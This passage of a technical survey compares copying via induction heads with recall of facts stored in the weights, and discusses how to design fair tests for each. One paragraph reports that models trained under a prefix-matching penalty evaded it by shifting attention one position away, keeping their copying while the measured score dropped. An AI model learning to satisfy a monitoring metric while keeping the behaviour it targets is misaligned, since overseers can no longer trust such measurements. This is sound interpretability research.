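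Removing nearly a third of the training signal might harm a model whichever tokens it removes. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a control model that left out the same number of tokens in each context but chose them at random. They ran it for the first 5,000 of the 19,900 training steps, which is long enough for copying to appear:

| Model at step 5,000 | Accuracy on random repetition | Loss on held-out text |
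|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random mask | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The random mask barely hurt copying, so HAPAX lost its copying ability because of which tokens its mask covered. The gap in copying was wider at this point than at the end of training, so HAPAX apparently recovered some of it later.

### Keeping the answer out of the examples

To find out what else had changed, the team used 34 tasks in which the model has to produce the answer itself, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. Each prompt contained five solved examples and a new question.

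A model can do well on some of these tasks by copying. The task of naming a musician's instrument has only four possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples, and a model can often get it by repeating one of their answers without knowing anything about the musician. As a second control, the researchers chose examples whose answers differed from the correct one.

On the standard prompts, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and HAPAX 19.5%. When the correct answer was kept out of the examples, the ordinary model fell to 15.1%, while HAPAX rose to 22.1%. The models then differed significantly on 28 tasks, and HAPAX scored higher on 26 of them.

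The 11 knowledge tasks matter most here because they test stored facts. "Excluded" in the table means the correct answer was kept out of the examples.

| Task | Ordinary, standard | HAPAX, standard | Ordinary, excluded | HAPAX, excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Country to currency | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Landmark to country | 32.8% | 36.6% | 31.0% | 39.2% |
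| National parks | 18.2% | 20.8% | 17.1% | 22.8% |
| Park to country | 12.8% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| Product to company | 18.6% | 19.5% | 15.5% | 25.9% |
| Next item in a series | 12.4% | 26.7% | 12.4% | 27.6% |
| Previous item in a series | 3.1% | 4.4% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Person to instrument | 23.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Person to occupation | 18.5% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Person to sport | 23.3% | 28.6% | 10.1% | 42.8% |
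| **Average** | **18.1%** | **18.8%** | **12.4%** | **21.4%** |

The three tasks about people account for almost 90% of the ordinary model's fall. On instruments, the ordinary model went from 23.9% to zero, so it had apparently been repeating answers from the examples. On the other eight tasks, HAPAX averaged about 5 points higher than the ordinary model with standard prompts and about 8 points higher with the answer excluded.

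These figures are good evidence that a model can learn facts and use them without strong copying, but weaker evidence that HAPAX has learned more than the ordinary model. Its training discouraged repeating a token that had followed the same cue before. When the correct answer is kept out of the examples, every answer HAPAX could repeat is wrong, so repeating less improves its accuracy. The effect is clearest in a task outside the table, classifying the sentiment of a sentence, which has few possible labels. Excluding the correct label from the examples cut the ordinary model's accuracy from 64.6% to 2.7% and raised HAPAX's from 17.4% to 36.8%, although neither model's ability to classify sentiment can have changed between the two tests.

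The fairest comparison comes from tasks where answers rarely repeat, so excluding the correct answer from the examples makes little difference. On capitals, HAPAX led the ordinary model by 12.7 points on standard prompts and by 11.6 with the answer excluded. Some of that lead may still come from the ordinary model copying wrong answers from the examples. The set has only 189 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 7 points.

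### Recall from the prompt

HAPAX did worse, however, when the answer was in the prompt. Of 28 tasks that ask for a word from the input, it did significantly worse than the ordinary model on 23 and better on only one. It picked the first of three listed words with 19.1% accuracy, against 94.9% for the ordinary model. At finding a person's name in a sentence, it scored 19.9% against 72.0%. On questions about a passage from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, it scored 5.4% against 14.5%.

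So HAPAX kept its stored facts but lost much of its ability to retrieve information from the prompt. These tasks may rely on the same circuits as strict induction, or HAPAX may still find the right word but assign a lower probability to any word that has recently appeared. Scoring only the listed words against each other would help to separate these explanations, since a general bias against repetition should lower the scores of all the listed words. In either case, the experiment doesn't show that a model can bind in-context facts without training on copying.

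### How far the HAPAX result reaches

The main comparison used one random seed per model, but Şahin and colleagues saw the same broad pattern when they trained two more pairs with other seeds, on different hardware and at a different numerical precision. With the answer excluded, both kinds of model stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then improved together, so weaker copying didn't delay the other abilities. The pattern also held in a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, where the ordinary model scored 16.5% and HAPAX 28.3% on the knowledge tasks with the answer excluded.

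HAPAX weakens copying but doesn't eliminate it, and the remaining copying could still support other abilities. A stricter version also masked tokens that were similar to earlier ones, such as "National" with and without a leading space. This removed 52.5% of the tokens and cut random repetition by 89% relative to the ordinary model. Average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9% on standard prompts and 12.8% with the answer excluded. The random-mask control was run only for the lighter mask, so the drop could come from losing copying or from losing about half of the training signal.

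Some prefix matching may arise without any reward for copying. The researchers took the output of an early layer with a previous-token head from the ordinary model at step 5,000, then inserted it into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, although those layers were untrained. A few heads seem to start with a slight tendency to match, which can appear once previous-token information is available. That information is also useful for things other than copying.

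The results count against the strong form of the 2022 proposal that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They also suggest that the proposal looked so convincing because its measure of in-context learning mostly reflected copying. The measure was how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In the ordinary model, this difference jumped when induction heads formed. In HAPAX, it got worse over training. When Şahin and colleagues used only positions that strict induction couldn't predict, the jump disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly.

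Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, reached a different conclusion, that in-context learning depends on induction heads. They used four models of 14 to 160 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. They estimated which training samples contributed most to the induction heads, then either blocked the model from learning from these samples or showed them twice. Changing no more than 10% of the samples in these ways delayed or sped up the formation of the heads, while changing random samples did not. In-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads, which they take as causal evidence for their conclusion.

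The two findings can both be right, because they concern different things. Any measure of in-context learning that copying improves should rise and fall with induction heads. The influential samples were also highly repetitive, with a lot of XML and LaTeX, and the models may have learned other things from them besides induction. Removing or repeating these samples had no lasting effect on the heads, whose scores ended up at similar levels. Copying evidently helps predict so much ordinary text that no small set of samples determines whether the heads form.

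### Adding practice at copying

By contrast, Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, gave models extra practice at copying. Their method, Bi-Induct, mixes short synthetic snippets into ordinary training text. A forward snippet consists of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens. A backward snippet reverses the second half. A third version of the method picks one of the two at random each time. At the start of training, a snippet preceded about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. The models had 0.13, 0.5 or 1 billion parameters, and all models of one size used the same amount of computation.

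Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets reliably increased induction-head activity. Their results at the two smaller model sizes support this, with induction heads appearing two or three layers earlier in the network and in slightly greater numbers. At 1 billion parameters, however, the model trained only on natural text had the earlier and higher peaks, and 12 of its heads had positive scores, compared with six in the best model trained with snippets.

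The backward snippets barely affected the scores for anti-induction heads, which earlier work had linked to retrieving the token before a match. The highest score in any model was about 0.04, in a model trained on forward snippets. The scores may have stayed low because every snippet had the same length, so a model could learn the reversal from position instead of by matching tokens. The same shortcut exists for forward snippets, where the token to copy is always 20 places back. Sabry and Belz measured the scores on 500-token sequences, so they would have missed any shortcut that depended on the snippets' shorter length.

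More training on copying did not reliably improve performance. On 14 standard benchmarks, the 1-billion-parameter models all averaged between 23.6% and 24.3%. On 19 simple tasks, more than half of which ask for a word from a list in the prompt, the model trained only on natural text scored 20.0%, while the models trained with snippets scored about 15%. The snippets replaced some natural text, which may explain part of this gap. The models trained with snippets were also worse at predicting ordinary text at every size.

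Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of heads in each layer by induction score, with a minimum of one. Their models had at most 24 heads per layer, so this meant removing one head from every layer. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads at random. The table shows accuracy on the 19 simple tasks and its relative change after each ablation.

| Parameters | Training text | Accuracy | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
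|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | Natural only | 5.3% | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| | Forward snippets | 4.1% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| | Backward snippets | 3.8% | −5.3% | +5.3% |
| | Both | 5.2% | −19.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 billion | Natural only | 9.6% | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| | Forward snippets | 7.8% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| | Backward snippets | 8.4% | −8.3% | −1.2% |
| | Both | 10.4% | −12.5% | 0.0% |
| 1 billion | Natural only | 20.0% | −19.5% | −4.0% |
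| | Forward snippets | 15.2% | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| | Backward snippets | 14.7% | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| | Both | 14.9% | −8.7% | −4.0% |

Removing induction heads hurt the model trained only on natural text the most at every size. Sabry and Belz infer that this model relies on a few essential heads, while training on the snippets produces spare heads that can replace one another. They distinguish a circuit that is present from one that is "load-bearing", which the model's performance depends on.

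The distinction is useful, but the results support this ranking only loosely. At 0.13 billion parameters, the scores are so low that removing random heads improved one of them by 17%. At 0.5 billion, the model trained with forward snippets loses the most once the effect of removing random heads is subtracted (14.1 points, against 10.4 for the model trained only on natural text). The evidence is strongest at 1 billion, where the model trained only on natural text still loses the most after the same subtraction.

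Lindqvist and Orvieto trained linear-attention models with sentences repeated from earlier in the same context, and gave more weight to tokens that are easier to predict with a longer context. Making these changes in the last 20% of training improved recall, including on benchmarks that test retrieval of information from documents, but made general language modelling slightly worse. Together, the two changes closed the gap with an ordinary softmax model on rare pairs repeated over long distances. Making both changes throughout the training of a KDA model improved recall further, without further worsening language modelling.

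These models were initially weak at copying, although they had plenty of capacity. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single layer of the same memory size directly on associative recall, it retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. Ordinary transformers already learn to copy well from natural text, which may be why extra training on copying helped Sabry and Belz's models so little. The repeated sentences also reward exactly what the rare-pair measure counts, so the benchmark gains are better evidence of wider recall.

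### Better copying with fewer induction heads

*Copy-Paste Language Models* changes the architecture instead of the reward. Its models have an extra component at the output that can point to any earlier position in the text:

1. The component compares the model's final vector at the current position with a key for each earlier position and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1.
2. It adds up the weights of all positions that hold the same token. The result is a probability for every token in the context.
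3. The model mixes these probabilities with its ordinary prediction. If $\lambda_t$ is the share given to copying at position $t$, then

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}(v) + \lambda_t\,p_{\text{copy}}(v).$$

The model sets $\lambda_t$ itself and learns when to copy from the usual loss, with no extra reward.

As mentioned earlier, these models copied random sequences better with 4 induction heads than ordinary models did with 13 to 15. They needed fewer because the count includes only attention heads inside the network, and the new component did much of what those heads do in ordinary models. On sequences of 2,048 tokens whose second half repeats the first, the version with full attention still predicted the repeat almost perfectly, while the matching ordinary model did worse than a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary.

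The component can also help with looser kinds of recall, because a position's key may draw on anything the network has stored there, not just the previous token. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning models on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from two paragraphs, and preventing the rest of the network from looking at the documents while it read the question. With five irrelevant paragraphs added, the models kept 90–97% of their usual accuracy using the copying component alone. Because the models were fine-tuned, this result doesn't show what they could do without that training, but it shows that counting induction heads can miss a mechanism that retrieves answers to real questions.

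### What a head score can stand for

A prefix-matching score can help researchers find candidate induction heads, and in an ordinary transformer a sudden rise in the score is a fair sign that the model has begun to copy. Problems arise when researchers treat the score as a measure of copying itself, or of how much a model relies on copying.

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to prevent copying by adding the average prefix-matching score of all heads to the loss. When they computed this penalty on random sequences, the model learned to avoid prefix-matching attention there but kept using it on natural text. When they computed it on the training text instead, the scores fell everywhere, but the model could still copy random sequences. Its heads had learned to attend one position away from the one used to compute the score. An earlier layer could have moved the token to that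 position, much as a previous-token head does.

Resetting the heads didn't work either. During training of a model with 160 million parameters, the team reset the weights of any head that scored above 0.3. The model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. The training text still rewarded copying, so the model kept learning to copy in other ways. A low score after such an intervention is therefore not evidence that the model has stopped copying.

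Conversely, a head with a high score may have no useful effect on the output. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads in HAPAX made the correct token less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

Even a head that does copy may not matter for the task a researcher cares about. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tests this by separating answers shown in the prompt from new combinations that the model must put together itself. Silencing the 16 heads with the highest induction scores in a Pythia model cut accuracy on the combinations already shown from 66% to 26% in one condition and from 81% to 56% in another, so the model did rely on these heads to copy. Accuracy on new combinations rose only from 3% to 7% and from 5% to 11%. If the model could already combine the parts and copying had only interfered, silencing the heads should have helped much more.

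In a recall test of a small transformer, the useful evidence is how much removing the high-scoring heads changes recall, compared with removing the same number of random heads. Removing several heads at once helps keep duplicate heads from hiding the effect. Repeating the ablation on both stated and reversed questions would show whether the two depend on the same heads.

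## Tests of facts stored in the weights

Match-and-copy can only output what is already in the prompt, so if a tester asks for France's capital without mentioning Paris, a correct answer has to come from the weights. The token that the test scores has to be absent from the prompt, and that token may be only part of the answer. Many tests score just the first token, so if the answer is "New York" and the prompt mentions New Delhi, a model can be scored as correct for copying "New".

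### Shortcuts that remain

The right answer can come from the weights even if the model never stored the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored where she was born, or it may be guessing from her Swedish-sounding name. When the researchers separated such cases, middle feedforward blocks mattered most for exact recall, while late ones at the last token were critical for guesses and rules of thumb. A researcher who counts every right answer as recall could therefore study the wrong part of the network.

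Three other shortcuts don't depend on clues in the name. A model can guess from the relation alone, as it can with in-context facts. It can favour common answers, such as a large country for any question about citizenship. It can also complete a sentence it memorised in training, which works only if the question keeps the original wording.

A tester can estimate how much of a model's score could come from guessing common answers by scoring a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer for each relation. Testing with new phrasings shows whether the model has only memorised particular sentences. Using invented names with randomly assigned answers removes the clues that real names give about the answers.

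### From stored pairs to stored facts

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test that combined stored and in-context associations in one small task. Most characters in its generated strings followed one another with the same probabilities as in a sample of Shakespeare, and a model can store these pairs in its weights. In each string, a few trigger characters always had one particular successor, but that successor changed from string to string, so the model had to find it in the context. During training, models learned the stored pairs first and developed the induction head later. Two-layer models predicted the in-context successors with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every string and 95% when they varied, while a one-layer model reached about 55%.

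A stored pair of this kind needs only one cue, the current character. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, introduced a task that needs two. It starts from a fixed table of facts, in which $a^*(s, r)$ is the answer for subject $s$ and relation $r$. They generate each prompt as follows:

1. Pick a subject and a relation.
2. Put them at two different random positions.
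3. Fill the other positions with random noise tokens, and end with a marker that is the same in every prompt.

The model must then output $a^*(s, r)$. For example, if the subject is France and the relation is "capital", the prompt might be "um France er ah capital oh" followed by the end marker, and the correct answer would be Paris.

The answer is never in the prompt, and the noise changes every time, so memorising whole sentences is of little use. The relation comes before the subject in about half of the prompts, so the task includes the reversed questions that caused so much trouble with in-context facts. Training and testing use the same facts because a model cannot work out a random fact it has never seen. The task measures how many facts a model can store and whether it can find them among irrelevant tokens.

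### How one layer can hold the facts

The basic component is an associative memory, a matrix that turns one vector into another. Give each input $x$ a random vector $e_x$ of length $d$ and each output $y$ a random vector $u_y$, all of length 1 in the geometric sense. To store the association from each $x$ to its output $f(x)$, add up one product per pair:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top.$$

Multiplying $W$ by $e_x$ gives $u_{f(x)}$ plus interference from the other pairs. Two random vectors overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so each of the other pairs adds about $1/d$ to an output's score, with a random sign. For $N$ pairs, the interference is roughly $\sqrt{N}/d$, which stays well below the correct output's score of 1 as long as $N$ is well below $d^2$. The matrix has $d^2$ parameters, so its capacity grows in proportion to its parameter count, apart from logarithmic factors. Orthogonal vectors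 would avoid interference, but only $d$ of them fit in $d$ dimensions, so the matrix would hold just $d$ pairs.

Nichani and colleagues prove that one transformer layer can use such memories to answer every question in their task. In both constructions, the attention heads attend from the end marker to subjects and relations, but not to noise. The constructions differ in where they store the facts.

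In the attention-only version, the heads turn "France" into the sum of all the answers about France, and "capital" into the sum of all capitals. Paris is in both sums and gets a score of 2, while every other answer gets 1 or 0. In the version with a feedforward block, the vectors for "France" and "capital" are added together, and the block maps their sum to Paris. Either way, the number of parameters has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts, $SR$ for $S$ subjects and $R$ relations. No design can do much better, because each fact takes at least $\log_2 D$ bits if its relation has $D$ possible answers.

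Trained models behaved as the proofs predict. Across networks of many shapes, the largest set of facts that a model could learn with 99% accuracy grew linearly with its parameter count. On a set of 1,024 facts, extra attention parameters could make up for a smaller feedforward block, and vice versa, provided attention was large enough to filter out the noise. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports the same linear relationship for one-layer models trained by gradient descent, at least in the most favourable settings.

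The attention-only version depends on an assumption that weakens the task as a test of binding. Nichani and colleagues give each relation its own answers, so no capital is also a president. Only one token can then be both an answer about France and a capital, so a model can find it without storing a link between subject, relation and answer. The assumption fails if Ana was born in Oslo and works in Rome, while Ben was born in Rome and works in Oslo. For Ana's birthplace, Oslo and Rome both score 2, with one point for being an answer about Ana and one for being someone's birthplace. A model that only adds up such scores can't choose between them.

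Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied this harder case, in which all relations share one set of answers. Their one-layer models learned a different solution. The vector for each subject held roughly the sum of its answers, each encoded in a way that depended on the relation, and the feedforward block picked out the answer for the relation being queried. To check this, the researchers froze the block and gave the model new subject vectors for a new set of facts. The model answered correctly without retraining, so the block had learned to select answers and the facts were in the subject vectors. These vectors are also learned parameters, so the facts are still stored in the weights, but a researcher who looked for them only in the feedforward block would miss them.

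### What guessing from the relation scores

One experiment by Nichani and colleagues used 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, which makes 64 facts and 32 different answers. The table gives the accuracy of several rules on such a set. These values are calculated from the design, assuming each subject's answer is drawn independently and uniformly from the relation's eight.

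| Rule | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any of the 32 answers at random | 3.1% |
| One of the relation's 8 answers at random | 12.5% |
| The relation's most common answer every time | about 26% |
| One of the subject's 4 answers at random | 25% |
| Stored fact | 100% |

When a relation has 16 subjects and each subject's answer is drawn at random from eight, a baseline of one in eight is too low. On average, about 4.2 of the subjects share the most common answer, so a model that has learned only the answer frequencies can score 26% by always giving that answer. If it has also stored half of the facts, it scores about 63%. With more subjects per relation, the answers are spread more evenly, and the score from frequencies alone falls towards 12.5%.

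Guessing from the relation alone is a much smaller concern when all relations share the same answers and each answer belongs to exactly one subject per relation, as in the task of Ravfogel and colleagues. Such guesses are right only $1/S$ of the time, where $S$ is the number of subjects.

### The order in which a model learns

Models pass through a stage of guessing from the relation during training. Nichani and colleagues trained a simplified model, a single attention layer without the softmax, on the 64 facts. At first the model spread its predictions over all 32 answers, with a loss of $\log 32 \approx 3.47$. The loss then fell to a plateau at $\log 8 \approx 2.08$, where the model ignored the subject and gave probability only to answers that fit the relation. Later the loss fell to zero. Nichani and colleagues call the plateau a hallucination stage because the model gives plausible but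 mostly wrong answers, such as a random capital for France. A softmax attention head with random embeddings went through a similar stage.

Guessing from the subject would have given a lower loss, $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, so the model didn't settle on the better guess first. Each relation appears in a quarter of the prompts and each subject in a sixteenth, so training has more chances to adjust how the model uses relations. The proof of this order requires far more subjects than relations. With these numbers of relations and answers, it needs at least 128 subjects, but the plateau appeared with 16.

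The order also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) analysed idealised versions of three optimisers on the same task, except that every fact had its own answer. Under plain gradient descent, the part of the prediction that depends on the subject takes about $\sqrt{S/R}$ times as long to reach a given accuracy as the part that depends on the relation. With $S = 64$ subjects and $R = 16$ relations, the predicted ratio is 2, and the measured ratio was close to it. Under Muon, which evens out the size of a weight update across directions, the ratio is near 1. Under an idealised form of Adam, the gap can be large, absent or reversed, depending on the vectors assigned to the tokens.

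A tester therefore shouldn't assume that a half-trained model is guessing from the relation. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, a guess from the relation alone is right 1.6% of the time, and a guess from the subject alone is right 6.3% of the time. As with joint recall, a tester could tell from the wrong answers which kind of guess a model is making.

### Inferring the relation from examples

In Nichani and colleagues' task, the prompt always names the relation. Two studies from 2026 start from similar stores of facts but leave the relation out of the prompt, so the model has to infer it from examples.

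*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) illustrates contextual recall with the prompt "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," which should continue with "Greece". The prompt doesn't specify that the answer should be a country rather than a date or building style. Copying an example's answer would give "Canada" or "Italy", and strict induction has nothing to match if "Parthenon" hasn't appeared earlier.

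In one experiment, a two-layer transformer with one head per layer was trained on 256 invented subjects, each with eight attributes. Each training sequence described a single subject. Each attribute followed 80 filler tokens whose statistics indicated which of the eight attributes came next, much as "is located in" indicates that a place will follow. After this pretraining, the model gave the right attributes in sequences of the same kind.

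That score alone doesn't fully establish that the model stores the facts in its weights. Each sequence has room for five facts about its subject, and the same fact can appear twice. Judging from the design, the answer to the last question has already appeared in about a third of sequences, so a clean measure would have to exclude those sequences. Even with them included, copying could explain only a minority of the right answers.

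On prompts made of example pairs, the pretrained model's accuracy was close to zero. It had stored the facts but couldn't retrieve them in this format. It may have failed to infer the attribute from the examples, or it may have output a filler token because one had followed every subject in pretraining. Either would produce a near-zero score.

Fine-tuning on example pairs for half of the subjects fixed the problem. The model also answered correctly about the other half, whose facts it had seen only in pretraining. It couldn't have got those answers by memorising the fine-tuning prompts, so fine-tuning must have taught it a new way to reach facts it had already stored. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found a similar transfer to subjects left out of fine-tuning, using invented biographies, but their questions named the relation.

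Vasudeva and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on examples with one to five filler tokens before each attribute, too few to identify it reliably. This model learned to handle example pairs without filler, a format absent from its fine-tuning examples.

To find out how this works, they built a simpler model with one attention layer and a separate token for each relation. After pretraining, one head attended to the relation token and raised the scores of all values of that type. Another attended to the subject and lowered the scores of values that belonged only to other subjects. After fine-tuning, the relation head attended to the answers in the examples instead, and again raised the scores of all values of the same type. If those answers were Canada and Italy, it would raise the scores of all countries, and the subject head would lower the scores of all but Greece, the subject's country.

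The relation head is easy to mistake for a copying head because it attends to answers in the prompt and raises their scores, which is what a copying score measures. But it raises the score of Greece, which isn't in the prompt, just as much. A better check would compare how much the head raises the score of an example's answer with how much it raises the scores of values of the same type that aren't in the prompt.

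The mechanism also explains why half of the subjects were enough. The relation head has to learn which values belong together, and most attribute types had only 32 values. If values are assigned uniformly at random, 128 subjects cover about 98% of them. The researchers confirmed that accuracy on new subjects rose with the number of different values in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning leaves out the facts about a held-out subject, but the values in those facts usually appear in the fine-tuning data as answers for other subjects.

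With 16 examples and 32 possible values, the right answer appears among the examples in about 40% of prompts. Vasudeva and colleagues kept these prompts, although Şahin and colleagues excluded such prompts in their tests of HAPAX. Keeping them hardly weakens Vasudeva and colleagues' conclusion, because a model that copied one of the examples' answers at random would be right only about 3% of the time.

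### A memory built in advance

Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, use prompts that contain two solved examples and a new subject, such as "Alice, New York, Bob, Chicago, Jack". Copying an example's answer is always wrong, because the three subjects are always different and no two subjects have the same answer for a given relation. All relations share the same set of possible answers, so a city in the examples could be a birthplace or a workplace, and the model has to use its stored facts about Alice and Bob to work out which.

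The researchers wrote the facts directly into the feedforward block of a one-layer transformer. Given any two parts of a fact, the block returns the third. In their theoretical analysis, fine-tuning leaves this memory unchanged and changes only how much attention the model pays to each position. The model first outputs the relation and then uses it to find the answer.

A model can store facts in its weights without being able to use them. In the smallest version, with three subjects, three answers and all six ways of pairing them, the untrained attention gives all six relations the same score, so the model picks the correct relation a sixth of the time. Fine-tuning first reduces the attention to the new subject, which rules out four relations, leaving only the correct one and one that swaps the examples' answers, pairing Alice with Chicago and Bob with New York.

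To see why these two are hard to separate, let $v_1, v_2, v_3$ and $v_4$ be the attention to Alice, New York, Bob and Chicago. The memory favours a relation when the subjects and answers it pairs both receive attention, so the scores differ in proportion to

$$(v_1v_2 + v_3v_4) - (v_1v_4 + v_3v_2) = (v_1 - v_3)(v_2 - v_4).$$

If all four attention weights are equal, the difference is zero, because the memory's input contains two people and two cities but no information about which person belongs with which city. The model avoids this by attending more to one example than to the other, and equally to the two tokens within each example. With weights of 0.35 each for Alice and New York and 0.15 each for Bob and Chicago, the difference is 0.04 in favour of the correct relation. An induction head would instead focus on the single token after a match.

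After fine-tuning on as few as eight prompts, the model could often name the relation with high accuracy, and it always completed the second step, finding the answer, without error. The same attention pattern appeared when the researchers trained the memory in the usual way instead of building it. These results support the view that a little fine-tuning can teach a model to use facts it already has.

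However, training helped the model considerably by supplying the correct relation as an intermediate step. Huang and colleagues prove that without this step, their partly fine-tuned model couldn't exceed one-third accuracy. Their analysis also restricted the first step's output to relations and the second's to answers. If a tester scores only the final answer, the model can also use elimination as a shortcut, guessing among the answers that the examples haven't used. Such a guess is right 17% of the time with eight subjects. With three, it is always right, even if the model has picked the wrong relation.

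### Filtering the questions for a pretrained model

Researchers who build their own data can keep the answer out of every prompt, but those who test an existing language model on a standard set of questions have to check whether the prompts contain the answers. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, studied what happens to old facts when OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, learns new ones. They began with 1,106 facts from the CounterFact dataset that the model already answered correctly. For 684 of these, more than 60%, the prompt contained the answer, for example when a product's name included its maker's, so the model could have copied it. They evaluated the model only on the other 422.

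They also made the new facts hard to guess. Some were about invented people, with employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages assigned at random, so the names gave no clue. Others were about real products whose manufacturers the model didn't know. None of these product names contained the answer, and no manufacturer accounted for more than 60 of the 1,415 facts, so a model that always named the same manufacturer could score at most 4.2%. They wrote each new fact in 15 ways, used 12 for training and kept 3 for the test. A model that had only memorised the training sentences should fail on the new wordings.

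The old facts had weaker controls. Palit and colleagues tested them with the original CounterFact prompts, so some of the 422 may come from familiar sentences or guesses based on a name. The next section covers what happens when a prompt contradicts a stored fact.

During fine-tuning on the invented people, OLMo's recall of the old facts collapsed when it had learned hardly any of the new ones. Recall then partly recovered without further training on the old facts, before slowly declining. With the real products, recall never recovered. In both cases, removing a single direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no such effect.

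A low recall score therefore doesn't show that the weights have lost a fact. In a simplified model of the same process, the new training pushed all predictions towards the new answers. Even when recall was lowest, the model still ranked the right answer to most old facts first among the old answers in the same group. In this case, comparing only a few candidates can reveal stored facts that don't appear in the model's unrestricted output.

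## The same question in pretrained language models

Researchers can't choose what a pretrained model such as Llama or Qwen has learned, so they have to build any controls into the prompts and interventions. Ordinary text also gives these models more ways to copy than an invented vocabulary does.

### Copying tokens and copying words

Many real words span several tokens. "Waxwing", for example, may consist of "w", "ax" and "wing". Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, asked whether some heads copy such a word as a unit. They studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tested each head as follows:

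1. They wrote a prompt with random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens followed by only "w".
2. They replaced everything in the first half, which left the model nothing to copy.
3. At the last random token, just before the final "w", they put back the output that the head had produced on the intact prompt.
4. They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" after the "w".

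A head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of "w" at that point. If a head raises the probability of "ax", one token later, it is probably carrying information about the whole word. As a control, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens. The largest effects were at least three times smaller, so these heads don't simply copy several tokens at a time.

Feucht and colleagues call them concept induction heads, using "induction" in the broad sense that Arora and colleagues also prefer. They also ranked the heads by how well they copied single random tokens, and few heads were near the top of both rankings. Before copying "windowpane", token-level heads attend to its first token, while concept-level heads attend to its last.

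To find out what each kind does, the researchers gave the models a list of ten words and had them continue a second, parallel list. They then removed the top heads from one ranking or the other by replacing their outputs with averages from unrelated text. In Llama-2-7B, the effects were clearly different:

| Second list | Token-level heads removed | Concept-level heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| The same nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
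| Translations, synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| The same English words | Little change | Little change |

Neither ablation affects every task, so each serves as a control for the other. Models can still copy English words after either ablation because the remaining route is enough.

After the researchers removed 32 token-level heads, the models began to paraphrase text instead of copying it exactly. Llama-2-7B left "not without pleasure" out of a literary sentence and changed "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent list comprehension. These are individual examples. The researchers chose to remove 32 heads because this showed the effect without stopping the copying altogether.

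Concept-level heads seem to carry meaning independently of language. The researchers took the outputs of 80 such heads from a prompt to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and inserted them into a prompt to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7B then produced the Chinese word for "child".

The split was less clear in Pythia-6.9B when the token-level heads were removed, and weaker for single-token words. It still matters for recall tests, because a model whose recall survives the removal of every head with a high prefix-matching score may be copying whole words by the other route. That copying wouldn't be binding, since the list tasks only require a model to find its place in the first list and take the next word in some form.

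### Who came next, and who has which trait

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found a version of induction that works on whole entities, and showed that the model they tested doesn't use it to link names with traits. Their main experiments used Qwen3-32B and lists of six people, each described in one sentence with one trait. In the example used here, the second to fifth people are Alice (tall), Bob (cool), Carol (funny) and David (brave).

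Bogdan and Lindsey first trained probes on longer descriptions of eight people. At the tokens describing one person, the probes recovered that person's trait almost perfectly and the previous person's trait with high accuracy. The model encodes the two traits in largely separate directions, which they call the current-entity and prior-entity slots. The tokens describing Bob, for example, encode both that he is cool and that the person before him was tall.

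The prior-entity slot resembles the record that a previous-token head writes in a small transformer, except that it describes a person instead of a token. To test whether the model uses it in the same way, the researchers asked the model who came after Alice. They prepared a second prompt in which Alice and Carol swapped places, which changed the right answer from Bob to David. Then they copied the vectors for Bob's and David's sentences from the second prompt into the first.

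Those two sentences are the same in both prompts, so their vectors differ only in the information they carry about the surrounding text. After the swap, the model's preference moved from Bob towards David. Replacing the keys had more effect than replacing the values, as one would expect if a head finds David by matching "Alice" against information stored at David's tokens.

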